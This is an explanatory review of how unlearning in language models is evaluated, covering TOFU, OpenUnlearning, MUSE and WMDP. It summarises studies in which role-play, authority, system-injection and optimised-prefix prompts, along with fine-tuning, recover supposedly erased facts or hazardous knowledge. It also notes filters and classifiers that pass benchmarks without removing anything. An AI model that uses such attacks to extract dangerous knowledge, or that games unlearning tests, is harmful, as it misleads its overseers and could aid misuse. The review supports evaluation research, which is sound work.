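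Almost no models passed at first. Maini and colleagues tried four simple unlearning methods, and none reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the 1% forget set. Some did on the larger sets, but only after the models had become unusable and often wrote gibberish. A model that assigns equally low probability to right and wrong answers can have the same truth ratios as the reference, so TOFU pairs forget quality with a second score, model utility. This score combines nine measurements on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts so that one very low value can pull down the total.

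Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% set and described it as close to the upper bound of 1.0. Forget quality is a p-value, though it is easy to misread as a mark out of one. With 40 questions, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 0.1 between the curves and 0.92 to a gap of 0.125, a difference of one question.

### Eight families of prompts

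Forget quality is also measured with only one plain wording of each question. In August 2026, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested what happens when the wording changes. On 30 November, the same researchers presented the work on the Microsoft Research blog in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), as evidence that a model can appear to forget information that can still be recovered.

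Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion weights, on all 200 authors and applied six unlearning methods to it. Four change the weights. NPO trains the model to make the forget-set answers less probable than in a reference copy of the model, and SimNPO does the same without the copy. AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers, and RMU disrupts the model's internal representations of the forget set. The other two, SPUL and ICUL, don't change the weights but add material to the prompt to steer the model away from the answers. The researchers ran the same standard tests on all six methods in OpenUnlearning, a shared software framework.

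The researchers then attacked the four weight-changing methods on the 1% forget set with eight families of prompts: role-play, authority, system injection, direct, hypothetical, multiple choice, structured chain-of-thought and completion. Each family had 40 questions, for a total of 320 responses per method. A second language model, the judge, scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

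| Method | Forget quality, 40 questions | 200 questions | 400 questions | Responses that leaked under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | Not attacked |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | Not attacked |

The "unprotected base model", presumably the fine-tuned copy before unlearning, leaked in 87.5% of responses. RMU lowered that by only 3.2 points, or about ten responses out of 320. Authority and system-injection prompts worked best, succeeding 82.5% to 90% of the time against every method, while multiple-choice prompts worked worst, at 45% to 70%. Completion prompts succeeded 95% of the time against RMU and 72.5% to 77.5% of the time against the other three methods, so resistance to one family of prompts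 was a poor predictor of resistance to another.

The small sample explains only part of the high forget-quality scores. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO also passed with 400 questions, where their scores imply gaps of roughly 0.04 or less. Their model utility stayed near 0.5, against 0.23 for SPUL, so they did not pass by producing gibberish. On the plain questions, their truth ratios do seem to be distributed much like the reference model's. But nobody attacked the versions that had unlearned 20 authors, so the strongest passes and the leakage figures come from different models.

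Sample size does cast doubt on another of the study's findings. Gupta and colleagues left the two prompt-based methods out of the attacks because their forget quality fell almost to zero as the forget set grew. Calculated from the p-values, ICUL's gap was 0.2 with 40 questions, about 0.125 with 200 and 0.12 with 400. Small samples tend to exaggerate gaps, so this does not prove that ICUL improved, but it is no evidence that it got worse. With ten times as many questions, the test was better at detecting a gap that had been there from the start.

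### How far to trust the leakage figures

The study reports no leakage rate for the plain questions under the same judge. Its main contrast is therefore between a p-value and a percentage of leaking responses, so part of the difference could come from the change in measure. Even the "direct" family produced leaks in 77.5% to 82.5% of responses.

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) did use one measure for both plain and hostile prompts. With the same four unlearning methods, 400 TOFU questions, a smaller model and a different judge, it found leaks on 0.25% to 4.75% of plain questions and 16.5% to 60% of questions under attack. This supports the claim that hostile prompts recover much more than plain ones. But the rates are well below those of Gupta and colleagues, and the methods ranked differently. RMU leaked most in their study and least in this one. A figure such as 75% for AltPO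 describes one combination of model, forget set, attack and judge, not the method's general leakage rate.

Gupta and colleagues list their use of a single small model as one limitation. They cannot say whether larger models, or ones with stronger safety training, would behave the same way. All the attacked models had also learned the facts in a short round of fine-tuning, and all 40 questions concerned just two authors.

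The judge is a more immediate problem. One of the researchers read ten responses without knowing the judge's scores and agreed with its verdict on seven. In two of the other three cases, the judge had counted an invention as a leak. One of these responses was about an author's parents, who were a florist and a game developer. The model made up an architect and a journalist, and the judge scored this 0.739, higher than some word-for-word recitals of the correct answer. An invented address would not disclose anything about the woman, although it could lead a stranger to someone else's home. In the third case, the model disclosed correct information, but the judge scored it 0.190, just below the threshold.

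Moving the threshold would not fix this. Four of the ten scores lay between 0.189 and 0.214, and the researcher judged the second and fourth lowest of these responses to be leaks, but not the first and third. The ten examples were picked to cover a range of cases rather than at random, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for the other 1,270. They show that the judge sometimes gives an answer credit for having the right form. This could matter especially for AltPO, which trains a model to give plausible false answers.

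Gupta and colleagues report, as a second check, a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and ROUGE across all 1,280 responses. This is weaker support than the high correlation suggests, because ROUGE has the same fault. It measures word overlap with the correct answer, so it can give a high score to a sentence that names the author but gives the wrong occupations for both parents.

The result was very different when the researchers translated the 40 questions into seven languages, without any hostile wording. They counted 33 leaks in 1,116 responses, or 2.95%. German had the highest rate at 10%, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. These figures are not enough to conclude that translation is a weak attack. A leak meant a ROUGE score above 0.3, and word overlap can easily miss a correct answer if the model replies in one language and the reference answer is in another. The paper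 does not state which language the reference answers were in. It also gives no rate for the model before unlearning, which had learned the facts only in English and might not have produced them in Hindi anyway. All four methods had identical rates in six of the seven languages, which suggests that the result depended more on the questions than on the unlearning.

Gupta and colleagues report no attacks on the retrained reference, which is the largest gap in the evidence. That model never learned about the two authors, so anything the judge counted as a leak from it would be a lucky guess or a mistake. Its leak rate would be the lowest that perfect unlearning could be expected to reach, and that rate is unlikely to be zero. The paper's showcase example is a SimNPO model that correctly names Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author whose surname is Al-Kuwaiti, and one of the ten responses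 in the manual check correctly states that an author is male. A model could get both right without having learned about either author. The prompts may also raise the measured leak rate. In research summarized by the UK's AI Security Institute, some unlearning evaluations gave models substantial new information during the test, in effect teaching them again.

How well the methods worked depends heavily on this missing number. If the reference leaks in a share f of its responses, then the part of the removable leakage that NPO removed is

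(87.5 − 72.8) / (87.5 − f).

If f is 0, this is 17%, and NPO achieved very little. If f is 50, it is 39%. If f is 70, it is 84%, which would mean that NPO worked fairly well and the judge was badly calibrated. The true floor is probably below 70, because several responses in the manual check repeat long, specific sentences from the training answers word for word, and no model could guess those. At least some of the information clearly survived unlearning. Measuring how much would probably have taken little extra work, since forget quality already requires a retrained reference model and the attacks need only 320 responses per model.

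## OpenUnlearning and the testing of the metrics themselves

The judge in Gupta and colleagues' study sometimes counted an invented answer as a leak, and ROUGE can produce the same error. Such errors are hard to detect on unlearned models because nobody knows for certain what those models still contain. Researchers can instead test a metric on models they trained themselves, some with the relevant facts and some without. A metric that measures knowledge should give higher scores to the models trained with the facts.

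In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 metrics. OpenUnlearning is the software framework that Gupta and colleagues used for their standard tests. In the version presented at NeurIPS, Dorna and colleagues count 13 unlearning methods and 16 evaluations across three benchmarks: TOFU, MUSE, which uses books and news articles, and WMDP, which uses questions about hazardous knowledge. They also released more than 450 checkpoints, or saved copies of models, that anyone can use to test a new metric.

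### Sixty models with known contents

The test used Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion weights, and TOFU's 10% forget set of 20 authors and 400 questions. Dorna and colleagues trained 60 models on the other 180 authors and divided them into two pools. Models in the positive pool also learned the facts about the 20 authors, from the original question-answer pairs, paraphrased answers or biographies. Models in the negative pool were trained on nothing more, on wrong answers to the same questions, or on biographies of real celebrities. Each pool had 30 models because its three training variants were each run with five learning rates and two stopping points.

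The wrong answers and the biographies make the test harder. The wrong answers contain the authors' names and follow the style of a TOFU answer, so a metric that mostly rewards style will score a model trained on them too high. A model trained on biographies has been given the facts, but not as answers, so a metric that depends on exact wording may miss them.

Faithfulness is the probability that a model drawn at random from the positive pool scores higher than one drawn at random from the negative pool, also known as the AUC. It is 1 for a perfect metric and 0.5 for one that ranks models at random. With 30 models in each pool, there are 900 pairs, so ROUGE, with a faithfulness of 0.79, ranked about 190 of them in the wrong order. The truth ratio, rewritten so that a higher value means more knowledge, had a faithfulness of 0.95 and ranked about 45 incorrectly.

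Every model in the pools was trained on all 20 authors or on none of them. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a metric would detect one remembered author among 19 forgotten ones. The 12 metrics did not include forget quality.

### How well a low score holds up

Dorna and colleagues also tested whether a low score can be trusted after someone alters the model. They used roughly 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods. In the relearning test, they trained each model on the whole forget set once more. In the quantization test, they stored each model's weights at lower numerical precision.

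Relearning teaches the facts again, so the score of any model should rise. The comparison is with a retrained reference that receives the same extra training:

R = min(rise in the reference's score / rise in the unlearned model's score, 1).

If the reference goes from 0.2 to 0.4 and the unlearned model from 0.2 to 0.6, R is 0.5. The faster recovery suggests that the unlearned model still held something that the metric had missed. Quantization adds no information about the authors, so it should not raise the score at all:

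Q = min(score before / score after, 1).

The paper's own symbols for "before" and "after" are inconsistent, and this form follows its written explanation.

The researchers excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility. For each metric, they also excluded models that the metric did not classify as unlearned, using the threshold that best separated the two pools. This suits someone who has a passing score and wants to know whether to believe it. But they therefore tested each metric on a different set of models, which may explain some of the differences in robustness.

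Robustness is the harmonic mean of R and Q, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness. A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, which prevents a metric that always returns the same number from scoring well, since it would be perfectly robust but uninformative.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
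| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference, Min-K | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Membership inference, Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength ranked first. It measures how much of the correct answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If an answer has 20 tokens and the model needs the first five, the score is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. Exact memorisation ranked second. It is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given all the correct tokens before each one.

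The top faithfulness scores are too close to rank. With 30 models in each pool, a score of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.04, or more if one accounts for the similarity among many of the models. Extraction strength leads the truth ratio because of its score on the relearning test, which was still only 0.68. In their conference slides, Dorna and colleagues concede that "no metric is truly faithful or robust".

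### MUSE and its privacy-leakage score

Membership inference did well on faithfulness and badly on robustness. Its use in unlearning benchmarks owes much to *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which set six criteria for an unlearned model. Three reflect the interests of the data owner, who wants the model not to recite the text, answer questions about it or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three concern the company, which needs the model to keep its abilities and unlearning to work with large forget sets and repeated requests.

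Shi and colleagues tested eight methods for making models with seven billion weights unlearn either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. Most methods reduced, to some degree, how much the models recited the text and how often they answered questions about it correctly, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. Many damaged the model's general usefulness, and the methods worked poorly when unlearning requests came one after another.

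The privacy-leakage score, PrivLeak, uses Min-K, an attack that looks at the least probable tokens in a passage. A passage from the training data usually contains fewer very improbable tokens than a new one. Let AUC be the probability that a random forget-set passage looks less familiar to the model than a random held-out one, which was never in the training data. Then

PrivLeak = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained reference) / AUC of the retrained reference.

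The reference model's AUC is usually about 0.5. If the unlearned model's AUC is 0.1, PrivLeak is −0.8, which means the model still assigns too high a probability to the forget set. If its AUC is 0.9, PrivLeak is +0.8, which means unlearning has made the probability of those passages abnormally low. Both are leaks, because an attacker could also infer that the woman used the shop from an abnormally low probability for her customer record.

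The score requires a retrained reference model and held-out text of the same kind. MUSE gets its held-out news text by splitting the articles at random. A shop would have to keep some comparable customer records out of training.

Forgetting too much also affects how methods rank. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU by combining scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. SimNPO came first with 0.53, and GradDiff, which reverses training on the forget set while training normally on the retain set, came last with 0.009. When they dropped the privacy score, GradDiff rose to first with 0.87 and SimNPO fell to sixth with 0.49. GradDiff scored 0.97 for forgetting, while the retrained reference, which is the ideal result, scored 0.31, so a ranking that rewards more forgetting without limit puts GradDiff far ahead of the ideal. NPO and AltPO, which comfortably passed the forget-quality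 test in Gupta and colleagues' study, scored 0.06 for privacy here, though on a smaller model and with different settings.

### Harmless changes to the questions

In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024), Thaker, Hu and colleagues argue that benchmark results can mislead even when nobody is attacking the model. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested forgetting and retention with separate sets of questions, although real questions often involve both.

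They put two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about an author in the forget set and the other about an author in the retain set. In their example, a retrained model failed to name the first author and named the second correctly. A model trained to decline forget-set questions refused to answer either. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions and then corrupts them, left this prompt unchanged, and the model named both authors. Across the 10% forget set, the refusal method and ECO both did much worse on the retain-set question when it was paired with a forget-set question. Gradient ascent, a cruder method that had looked weaker when the questions were asked separately, did about as well on the retain-set question either way.

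Thaker and colleagues also changed multiple-choice questions on general subjects, from the set that WMDP uses to check retention. They replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the texts to be unlearned, and kept the right answer. The original model generally did slightly better with the new option, but the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU dropped by 28%, to nearly the level of guessing.

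They also showed that a simple filter can pass the tests without changing the model's weights. The filter searched each question and answer for the names of the forgotten authors and substituted a refusal if it found one. It caught all but one of the 400 questions in the 10% set and blocked no retained ones. ECO's classifier for WMDP relied on the word "college" in an introductory line that the testing software added to the retained questions. Without that line, its accuracy was 37%, worse than guessing.

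The meta-evaluation in OpenUnlearning would not have caught any of this. It examines metrics of forgetting, and it checks utility only with TOFU's standard separate questions. All the models in its pools are also weights with no filter around them, so the metrics' faithfulness scores don't carry over to a chatbot with a filter in front of it. A tester who holds the weights can bypass the filter and measure extraction strength directly, but one who can only send prompts would get a score near zero. Dorna and colleagues did correct one related fault by replacing TOFU's original questions, which the models had seen in training, with paraphrases. They also list Thaker and colleagues' criticism among the limitations of their own work.

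### Tests that may teach the model

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, raise the opposite worry, that a test can make successful unlearning look like failure. Three of them had helped design TOFU. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on some of the questions. The model then did significantly better on questions about invented authors it had never encountered. The invented authors evidently share learnable patterns, so further training on the retain set may improve a model's answers about the forget set even if unlearning had removed all its knowledge of that set.

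Prompts can also add information. One earlier attack used a search to find a 100-token string that, when placed before any WMDP biology question, made an unlearned model answer correctly about 55% of the time. Feng and colleagues calculate that answering some 1,300 four-option questions at that accuracy takes about 1,430 bits of information. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so the string itself could in principle contain the answers.

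That limits what the string could hold, but it is much weaker evidence of what the string did hold. The attackers optimised their string on fewer than ten questions, and those questions could not have supplied the answers to all the others. Feng and colleagues also trained a copy of a small model on the entire test, then used seven questions to find a string that worked on the copy. Placing this string before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. But the original model may have contained more biology knowledge than its first score reflected, and the string may have helped to draw it out. The experiment makes it plausible that a prompt can teach a model answers, but does not show how much of the earlier result this explains.

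Feng and colleagues give more direct evidence on answer formats. With an optimised string in place, accuracy was 53.9% when the tester took the letter (A to D) to which the model assigned the highest probability, but 26.3% when the model had to write out the answer. Readers would get a very different impression of what the model had forgotten depending on which number was reported. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish results for several formats and state how much information their test allows an attacker to add.

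OpenUnlearning's relearning score partly addresses the teaching problem by giving the retrained reference the same lesson as the unlearned model and comparing how fast they learn. This assumes that two models with no knowledge of TOFU's fictional authors would learn at the same speed, but a model that has just been through unlearning might be quicker or slower for unrelated reasons. The hostile-prompt metric avoids the teaching problem by using one fixed opening, "Sure, here is the answer:", which contains no facts. OpenUnlearning does less to address differences in format. Some models learned from biographies, but every metric was still applied to TOFU's questions and answers, with no multiple-choice version.

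### Known locations and generated questions

The pools establish whether a model was trained on a fact, but not where in the weights the fact is stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) fixed the location in advance. They divided 1,200 invented people, with details such as phone numbers and driver's licences, into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights available to it. Training on text about someone in a group updated only that group's weights. Training on ordinary text, mixed in to preserve general abilities, updated all the weights. The researchers used three groups as the forget set and three as the retain set, in models with one billion and seven billion weights.

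A tester can therefore check whether an unlearning method changes the weights that hold the details it is meant to remove. Boglioni and colleagues report that leading methods looked strong when judged by the models' answers, but were highly imprecise in which weights they changed, and attacks recovered the details. When they gave a simple method the location of the relevant weights, it erased the details well and resisted the attacks. This supports the suspicion that many methods block access to a fact without removing it from the model.

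How far it applies to ordinary models is uncertain. Normal training does not confine a person's details to a random 5% of the weights, and without that boundary, methods that depend on finding the right place may work better or worse. Precision is also only a means to an end, since the woman does not care which weights the company changed as long as nobody can recover her record from the resulting model.

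Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) have varied the questions instead. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, they propose a framework that generates new tests for each model. According to the project's website, *Beyond the Unlearning Mirage*, the software elicits facts from the model before unlearning and then builds questions from them. Some questions are direct, some use an alias and others require several steps. For the woman, an alias might be her maiden name, and a question requiring several steps might be which street the person who objected to a certain planning application lives on.

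An analysis of the models' internal activity suggests that multi-step questions can succeed because they can use pathways that often remain intact after unlearning, while direct questions usually depend on a dominant pathway that unlearning disrupts. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible conclusion by mapping related facts and having a language model judge whether the forgotten fact can be inferred from them. They find that current evaluations tend to overestimate unlearning. The evidence on aliases is mixed, however, since most methods tested in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) held up when questions used an alias for the person to be forgotten.

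These generated questions concern knowledge the model already had, so there is normally no retrained model to compare with. If the model names the woman's street, it may have inferred it from the planning minutes, and the answer therefore does not show that the customer record is still in the weights.

### What a validated metric leaves open

The scores in OpenUnlearning's meta-evaluation all come from one model with a billion weights. A larger model may store facts more redundantly or be better at recovering them from a hint, and either could change which metric works best. The threshold for a pass is even less likely to suit other models, since the researchers chose it to separate those particular pools. A company would need some comparable models of its own before it could apply the threshold to its model.

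All the facts were also learned in a short round of fine-tuning on TOFU. Facts learned in pretraining may come from many documents and be connected to much else the model knows. Repeating the test for such facts would require training dozens of models from scratch, some with the facts and some without. LACUNA comes somewhat closer because it adds its invented people during continued pretraining on several billion tokens, but it artificially limits where the model can store the facts.

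A metric can also lose its value once developers use it as a target. Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 rounds of tuning, chose the settings by forgetting and utility scores, and then used the same scores to rank the methods. They consider this legitimate because the forget set is known in advance and the purpose of unlearning is to erase it. But the roughly 400 models in the robustness test came from methods that were not designed to defeat extraction strength, so that metric's robustness score of 0.85 may not hold for a method that is.

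It would not be difficult to defeat, because extraction strength counts a completion only if every remaining token is correct. Suppose the woman's record is 20 tokens long and the last token is the final digit of an order number. If the model recites her name, street and house number but always gets that digit wrong, it never completes the record perfectly, however much of it the prompt includes. Extraction strength is then 0, while exact memorisation is 0.95 if the other 19 tokens are correct. Using both metrics would expose this trick, and a regulator could make others harder by withholding some of its metrics and questions until the developer has finished tuning.

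## WMDP and the removal of hazardous knowledge

TOFU and MUSE test whether a model has lost the contents of particular documents. Safety researchers have the broader aim of removing knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. For this purpose, traces of one virology paper can remain in the weights as long as nobody can get dangerous help from the model.

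### Questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. An exam on how to make weapons would help attackers, so experts wrote questions about precursors to the dangerous knowledge, components of it and closely related topics. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

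The experts withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for the withheld ones, although a change that stopped a model from handling multiple-choice questions without removing its knowledge would also have lowered both scores.

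Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, CUT, which pushes the model's internal representations of hazardous text towards those of a novice while holding its representations of ordinary text in place. Later papers use a similar method, RMU, which pushes the representations of hazardous text in a random direction. CUT reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an openly available model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But on MMLU's virology questions it fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, so the model had also lost harmless knowledge.

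Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed for malicious use, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a plan. Inferring a lack of knowledge from a low score is reasonable for a model that was not trained on the subject, but much less safe for one trained specifically to score badly.

### What a score near 25% can mean

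Testers usually count the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer. A model may score 25% because it knows nothing about the subject, or because it always picks D even though it knows the answers.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model could therefore beat chance without knowing any virology, and a model that scores 25% may have lost its ability to exploit patterns in the options instead of its knowledge. To reduce this problem, the researchers removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options together. The tester compares the probability the model gives to each answer separately.

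*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3 8B Instruct and tests the resulting models on WMDP's biology questions, both with and without answer options. In one example, the models unlearned with NPO and RMU both picked a wrong letter, which counts as successful forgetting, but both produced nonsense when they had to write out an answer.

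They then scored each written answer by whether it was factually consistent with the original model's answer. NPO and RMU could have the same multiple-choice accuracy but quite different scores on this measure. Multiple-choice and written tests also gave different results for the abilities the models were supposed to keep. NPO did about as well as RMU on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but much worse at following instructions and solving mathematics problems, which require written answers. DPO, which trains the model to prefer a refusal on hazardous questions, had no clear advantage over NPO on MMLU, but did about as well as the original model on those two written tests.

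On open questions, a broken model looks as if it has forgotten everything, because the nonsense it writes is not consistent with any answer. NPO and related methods generally had the best forgetting scores in the study, on both multiple-choice and written answers, and Fan and colleagues attribute this to damage to the models' ability to write. Open questions are still an improvement, because a tester who reads the answers can see the nonsense.

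### Recovering answers through prompts

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (August 2026), Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya extended WMDP with three attacks and with harmless questions close to the hazardous topics. They wrote 100 of these questions for biology and 100 for cybersecurity with the help of GPT-5.2. They tested five unlearning methods on two models. Among these methods, ELM trains a model to answer like a novice, and OrthoGrad adjusts each unlearning update so that it doesn't conflict with training on retained text. One attack uses the model's weights to search for a hostile prefix, and the other two need only prompt access. The table gives the biology results as percentages.

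| Model | Method | WMDP biology | Highest score under attack | MMLU | Neighbouring safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 69.1 | Not attacked | 60.1 | 100 |
| | RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| | ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 53.9 | 48 |
| | NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |
| | SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| | OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 38 |
| Zephyr-7B | None | 65.9 | Not attacked | 58.7 | 98 |
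| | RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 47 |
| | ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 28 |
| | NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 26 |
| | SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 67 |
| | OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 36 |

On the standard test, RMU and SimNPO look equally good on Llama-3-8B. Under attack, the SimNPO model recovered most of the original accuracy, but the RMU model recovered hardly any. The attack that used the weights was usually the strongest. It raised OrthoGrad's score on Llama-3-8B to 62.5%, while both prompt-only attacks left it just below 25%. A company that keeps its weights private would therefore get much more protection from these methods than one that publishes them.

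Diamant and colleagues interpret RMU's result on Llama-3-8B as robust erasure, but the model's other scores suggest that it was badly damaged. It lost 20 points on MMLU and scored 26% on safe questions about neighbouring topics. The version unlearned for cybersecurity scored 23.0% on MMLU, which is below chance, and an attack can't extract dangerous answers from a model that can barely answer anything. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B is better evidence of erasure because it kept nearly all of its MMLU score and reached only 36.4% under attack, though it lost about half its accuracy on the safe questions.

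The original models got 96% to 100% of the safe questions right but only about 60% of MMLU questions, so the options in the safe questions may give the answers away. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones.

The researchers also retested all the unlearned models with solved example questions placed before the safe biology questions, and the scores give a clue about what happens to the answer format. Of the 20 scores, 14 were exactly 25 out of 100. Random guessing would give exactly 25 about one time in eleven. It is more likely that these models chose the same letter every time and that the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters.

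By contrast, the ELM version of Zephyr-7B improved from 28% to 93% on the safe questions after it was given solved examples of the same kind, so it had kept the knowledge that the plain test suggested it had lost. Solved questions from ordinary biology exams also raised its score on the hazardous questions from 26.6% to 55.8%. That is slightly above the 54.1% in the table, which covers only the three formal attacks and so omits this worse result.

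### Relearning once the weights are public

Unlike the attacks above, relearning changes the model's weights through further training. In 2024, Li and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model unlearned with CUT restored its performance on the cybersecurity questions. Their paper describes the fine-tuning text in one place as harmless computing material and in another as the material to be unlearned. The difference matters because an attacker who can use harmless text does not have to collect anything dangerous.

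CUT's developers designed it for companies that keep their weights private, and they stated that it did not remove the risk from open models. A company that runs the model on its own servers can monitor prompts, refuse suspicious fine-tuning jobs and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy and alter them, and the company can't recall the copies. According to O'Brien and colleagues, researchers had consistently undone existing protections with a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer, where a step is one update of the weights.

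Relearning can also happen by accident, because businesses often fine-tune open models on their own documents. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which disrupts an already trained model's processing of harmful text, and found that it quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary text unrelated to biology.

Fan and colleagues found that further training on the hazardous subject brought back more knowledge than training on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. NPO and related methods generally resisted training on the hazardous subject better than RMU did, but RMU resisted unrelated training better than NPO on multiple-choice questions. A developer who tested only one kind of training could easily choose the wrong method for the other. Most methods with added protection against tampering did better on both.

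They also found that storing the weights at lower precision reduced several models' general ability more than their scores on hazardous knowledge. A low score after such a change may only show that the model has become worse overall.

### Predicting relearning without an attack

Relearning attacks take time and computing, and when one fails, a different one might still have worked. It would help to be able to predict from the weights how well unlearning will last. Earlier work proposed measuring how far the weights had moved from the original model. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (August 2026) object that random damage also moves the weights a long way, and they propose looking at which weights have changed.

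Their score starts with the strength of the signal that reaches each weight *w* when the model processes sample texts. Write f for the signal from the forget set and r for the signal from the retain set. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the importance of the weight to each set is

F = |w| × f/r and R = |w| × r/f.

D is the square of the change that unlearning made to the weight. Taken over all the weights in the chosen layers, the score is

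FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where cos measures how closely two patterns match, regardless of their size. A high score means that unlearning mainly changed weights that matter to the forget set and left alone those that matter to the retain set. Training can move a weight only if the training text sends a signal through it. Later training on harmless text should therefore leave such changes largely in place. The argument is weaker if the attacker also has the forgotten text.

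Chen and colleagues tested the score on TOFU with two models, with one and three billion weights. Over 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between FRAG and the amount relearned was −0.78, where −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less relearning. The correlation for distance was −0.36. These figures come from an attack that used both forget-set and retain-set text. Without the researchers' own unlearning method, which was built on the same principle, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

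Much of this success comes from FRAG's ability to tell two types of method apart. Pruning methods, which set selected weights to zero, had average scores between 0.39 and 3.74. The other methods, which change nearly all the weights slightly, scored 0.007 or less. For the smaller model, the average scores of these other methods are in exactly the wrong order. The model relearned least after NPO, which had the lowest score, and most after RMU, which had the highest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG distinguishes poorly between these methods. A developer could use it to predict that pruning will last longer than NPO, but not to choose between NPO and RMU.

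The evidence on hazardous knowledge is more limited. It covers three unlearned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, tested on the WMDP cybersecurity questions with an attack that used only harmless text. The original model scored 58.3%. RMU lowered this to 47.9%, and the attack raised it to 55.2%, reversing about 70% of the drop. The researchers' own pruning method lowered the score to 42.9%, and the attack did not raise it again. The score after the attack was 41.7%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing, and the model's MMLU score had dropped from 78.8% to 66.8%.

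FRAG is therefore useful for deciding which models to test fully, but it can't replace the full test. Outsiders also can't calculate it without the original weights, which a developer may have good reason not to release.

### The cost of recovery as a guarantee

Nobody can promise that an open model will never give dangerous help, because an attacker with enough material could teach the subject to a model that had never seen it. A realistic guarantee would instead state a minimum cost. Let C(M, s) be the least an attacker must spend to bring model M up to a score s on a test of hazardous knowledge. The developer would claim that

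C(unlearned model, s) ≥ c,

and would give c separately for data, computing and skill, since an attacker may have plenty of one and little of another.

Recovering knowledge from an unlearned model is best compared with teaching it to a model that never had it. If the two take equal effort, unlearning has worked as well as it could. If recovery takes a hundredth of the effort, most of the knowledge was probably still there. The TOFU experiments by Chen and colleagues show how large the difference can be. Training on a mixture of forget-set and retain-set text raised the extraction strength of the retrained reference model from 0.064 to 0.071, and that of the RMU model from 0.105 to 0.742. Diamant and colleagues had no such reference model to attack, so their study lacks this comparison, as do Gupta and colleagues' attacks on TOFU.

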